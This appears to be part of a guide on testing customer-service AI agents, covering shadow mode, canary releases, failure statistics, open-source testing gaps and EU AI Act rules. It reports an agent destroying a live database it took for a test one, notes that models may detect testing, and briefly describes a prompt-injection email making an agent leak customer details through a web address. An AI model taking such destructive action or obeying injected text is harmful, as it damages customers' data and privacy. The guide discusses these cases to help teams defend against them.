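Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a similar case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov draws a lesson about unrestricted permissions. Checking that the agent's credentials worked only on the test database would probably have prevented the loss. Testing whether the agent could tell the two environments apart would have been less reliable, because the agent might pass whenever the environments had clear names.

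In each case, checking what the agent could access would have been a better safeguard than testing what it would do. The same is true of the test runs that reached live systems in 2026.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker's involvement. Cyera sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Calculating a failure rate from the count would also require knowing how many agents are in use.

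### Why engineers test in production anyway

Many software engineers test in production on purpose because no staging copy fully matches the live system. A staging copy has less traffic and tidier data, and the outside services it connects to may behave differently when real money is involved. Some engineers also practise chaos engineering, in which they deliberately break parts of a live system to check that the rest keeps working.

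The argument is even stronger for agents, because simulated customers are too cooperative and a model may detect that it is being tested. Huo and colleagues expect users to run into situations that no test suite anticipated. They advise teams to let users report odd behaviour and to match each report with the agent's trajectory.

But this argument supports monitoring a tested agent and doesn't justify skipping the tests. Tests in a replica that miss one fault in five still catch the other four before they hurt anyone. Huo and colleagues want a full test in a staging environment before release, and argue that failures found there are orders of magnitude cheaper to fix, though they give no figures.

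### Shadow mode, canary releases and other ways to limit the damage

A team can start with shadow mode, in which the agent receives live inputs but the software records its actions without carrying them out. The shop's staff would still answer every email while the agent worked on a copy. The agent could read the real orders, but the software would only log its refund calls. The shop would then compare the agent's decisions with its staff's and have someone read the cases where they differ, since the staff may be wrong.

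The agent can process every email because no customer depends on the result. At 10,000 sessions a day, it would have a 95% chance of encountering the one-in-1,000 failure within about seven hours, but somebody would still have to notice the failure in the log.

Shadow mode reveals much less about what happens after the agent's first action. If the agent asks which of two kettles the customer means, the customer never sees the question and replies to the staff's email instead. The software also has to return a result when the agent calls the refund tool, and if that result is always a success message, the agent never has to deal with a timeout.

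Shadow mode also carries some risk, because the agent reads real personal data and can leak it even through a read-only tool. For example, if the agent could open web pages, an attacker's email might get it to request a web address that contains a customer's details. The shop should block any outside connection the agent doesn't need.

The next step is usually a canary release, in which a small share of live traffic goes to the new version. The agent's actions are now real, so the shop can see how customers reply and what happens when the bank rejects a refund. Running the old version at the same time makes the comparison fair, because an event such as a courier strike would affect both.

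The shop should choose customers for the canary at random. If the new version handled only small orders, the results wouldn't apply to large ones. Each customer should also stay with one version, so that a conversation doesn't switch versions halfway through.

The shop can also expand the agent's permissions gradually, in line with official advice to begin with low-risk tasks. At first the agent drafts replies and refunds for staff to approve, so the shop can see how often staff have to correct it. Under the shop's pass marks, 600 drafts without a wrong payment would show a wrong-payment rate below 0.5%, if the drafts are representative. Later the agent might pay refunds of up to $25 by itself, and then up to $100.

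That assumes the staff check each draft carefully, and they may stop doing so after approving hundreds of good ones. The shop could occasionally slip in a draft with a deliberate mistake to see whether they catch it, as long as the software blocks that draft from going out.

Finally, the shop needs a way to roll back to the previous version. A rollback prevents further failures but can't retrieve money or emails that the agent has already sent. Rehearsing it shows how long it takes and whether the old version can pick up conversations that the new one began. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. At ten failures a day, that delay would affect another ten people. It may be quicker to switch the agent off and send all emails to staff until the old version is ready.

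### How long a canary has to run

A canary release limits how many people a failure can hurt, but it also makes the failure take longer to appear. If a service with 10,000 sessions a day sends 1% of them to the new version, that version gets 100 sessions a day. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs in one of every 1,000 sessions would then need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of appearing.

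| How often the failure occurs | Sessions for a 95% chance of meeting it | Time at 100 sessions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 300 days |

The canary is still much safer than a full release. If the team always takes three days to notice a failure after it first occurs, a failure in a full release would affect about 30 more people in that time, compared with an average of 0.3 in the canary.

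The team loses much of this protection if it ends the canary too early. After two days, it has seen 200 sessions, and a failure that affects one session in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in any of them. If the team then releases the version to everyone, about ten people a day will experience the failure.

Small companies have to wait even longer. The shop gets 2,000 emails a week, so a 5% canary would handle 100 a week and need about 30 weeks to reach the same 95% chance. The agent will probably have changed by then. For rare failures, the shop has to rely on edge-case tests and limits in its software.

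A small canary is more useful for common failures. If the old version gets 5% of emails wrong, an equally good new version should make about five mistakes in a week of 100 emails. By chance, it would make seven or more in about 23% of weeks, but ten or more in only about 3%. The shop could decide beforehand to stop the canary after ten mistakes in a week, or immediately after any veto action.

A canary release that runs without incident is weak evidence that the agent can resist attacks. Fraudsters may not target the agent until they hear that someone has made money from it, and if the new version gets only 5% of traffic, most of their emails would go to the old one.

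### How much testing teams do

Published code gives some idea of how teams test their agents. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and recorded which kinds of test their files contained:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional tests or specifications | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
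| Evaluations, benchmarks, or adversarial and similar tests | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests specifically for prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Most of these teams do test their agents, but mainly in the ways they would test ordinary software. Even an agent with tests for attacks may not resist them. Hermes has prompt-injection tests, yet VERA's automated attackers succeeded against it in more than 90% of runs.

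*Tangent*, a 2026 study led by Rangeet Pan, found that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance and similar qualities. Most of those tests concern security, and far fewer cover performance, memory or resilience. Huo and colleagues, who include Pan, cite the study without giving the number of projects. The 7–8% share is compatible with the 60.5% figure, because a project with a thousand tests counts towards the 60.5% even if only one of them concerns security.

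Huo and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shortage. Teams can't measure performance well without realistic traffic, which they often don't have before release. Attacks are hard to write systematically, and software for building agents rarely lets a tester inject faults. A team that doesn't solve these problems is likely to learn about slow responses, attacks and broken tools from its customers.

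These figures may not apply to companies that keep their code private. Open-source projects include experiments that nobody uses for serious work, which would make testing look rarer than it is among commercial agents. On the other hand, a test in a project's files may be poor, or the team may never run it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union will soon require some AI systems to be tested before release. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or is part of certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

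The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to test a high-risk system before placing it on the market or putting it into service. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand, much as the shop chooses its pass marks before it sees the results. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no numbers.

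Official technical standards could eventually fill in the details. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which has since been updated. The delay is one reason why the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to test:

| Rule | Date |
| --- | --- |
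| General date of application of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Every member state must have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2027 |
| Testing before market entry, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Testing before market entry, for products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision. Despite the name, it isn't a technical sandbox.

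A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agents change often, so their exemption will depend on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change.

Article 60 of the Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Such a test doesn't legally count as a release, so the provider can run it before completing the formal assessment that a release requires. The provider needs a testing plan and the participants' informed consent. Outside a regulatory sandbox, the test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to another six. Authorities can make unannounced inspections, and the provider remains liable for any damage.

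Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. The 2026 regulation extended it to many of the products in Annex I, and member states may allow similar tests for the rest. The regulation didn't postpone Article 60, so the article has presumably applied since 2 August 2026.

These conditions address some objections to using customers as the first test, especially the lack of consent. But Article 60 allows real-world testing "at any time" before market entry, and that wording doesn't require the provider to test the system in a controlled environment first.

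The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 9 would not require the shop to test it. The shop could still apply the idea of consent by telling customers in the canary group that a new AI agent is handling their request and letting them choose a member of staff instead.

### Questions to ask about a live test

These questions help to distinguish a sound live test from a missing test programme:

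- **What did this version do before it went live?** The team should have results from normal, edge-case and adversarial scenarios. If it has only a demonstration that went well, customers are the first test.
- **What can the live test reveal that earlier tests could not?** "How customers react when the bank rejects a refund" is a good answer. "Whether the agent works" is a warning sign.
- **How much damage could the agent do before someone stops it?** The answer should come from limits in software that someone has tried to break. With refunds capped at $100 per order and 100 emails a week, each about a single order, the shop could lose at most $10,000 a week in refunds.
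- **Who would notice a failure that produces no error message?** Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, along with regular reading of sampled trajectories.
- **What result would end the test?** The team should have written this down before the first live session.
- **Is the test long enough?** Two quiet days with 100 sessions each say very little about a one-in-1,000 failure.
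- **When did someone last practise stopping the agent and restoring the data?** A backup that nobody has ever restored may not work.
- **Do the people affected know about the test, and can they refuse?** If the team would be embarrassed to tell them, it probably isn't ready to expose them to the agent.
- **What happens after a live failure?** The team should turn it into a regression test. If it only apologises and edits the prompt, later customers may run into the same failure.
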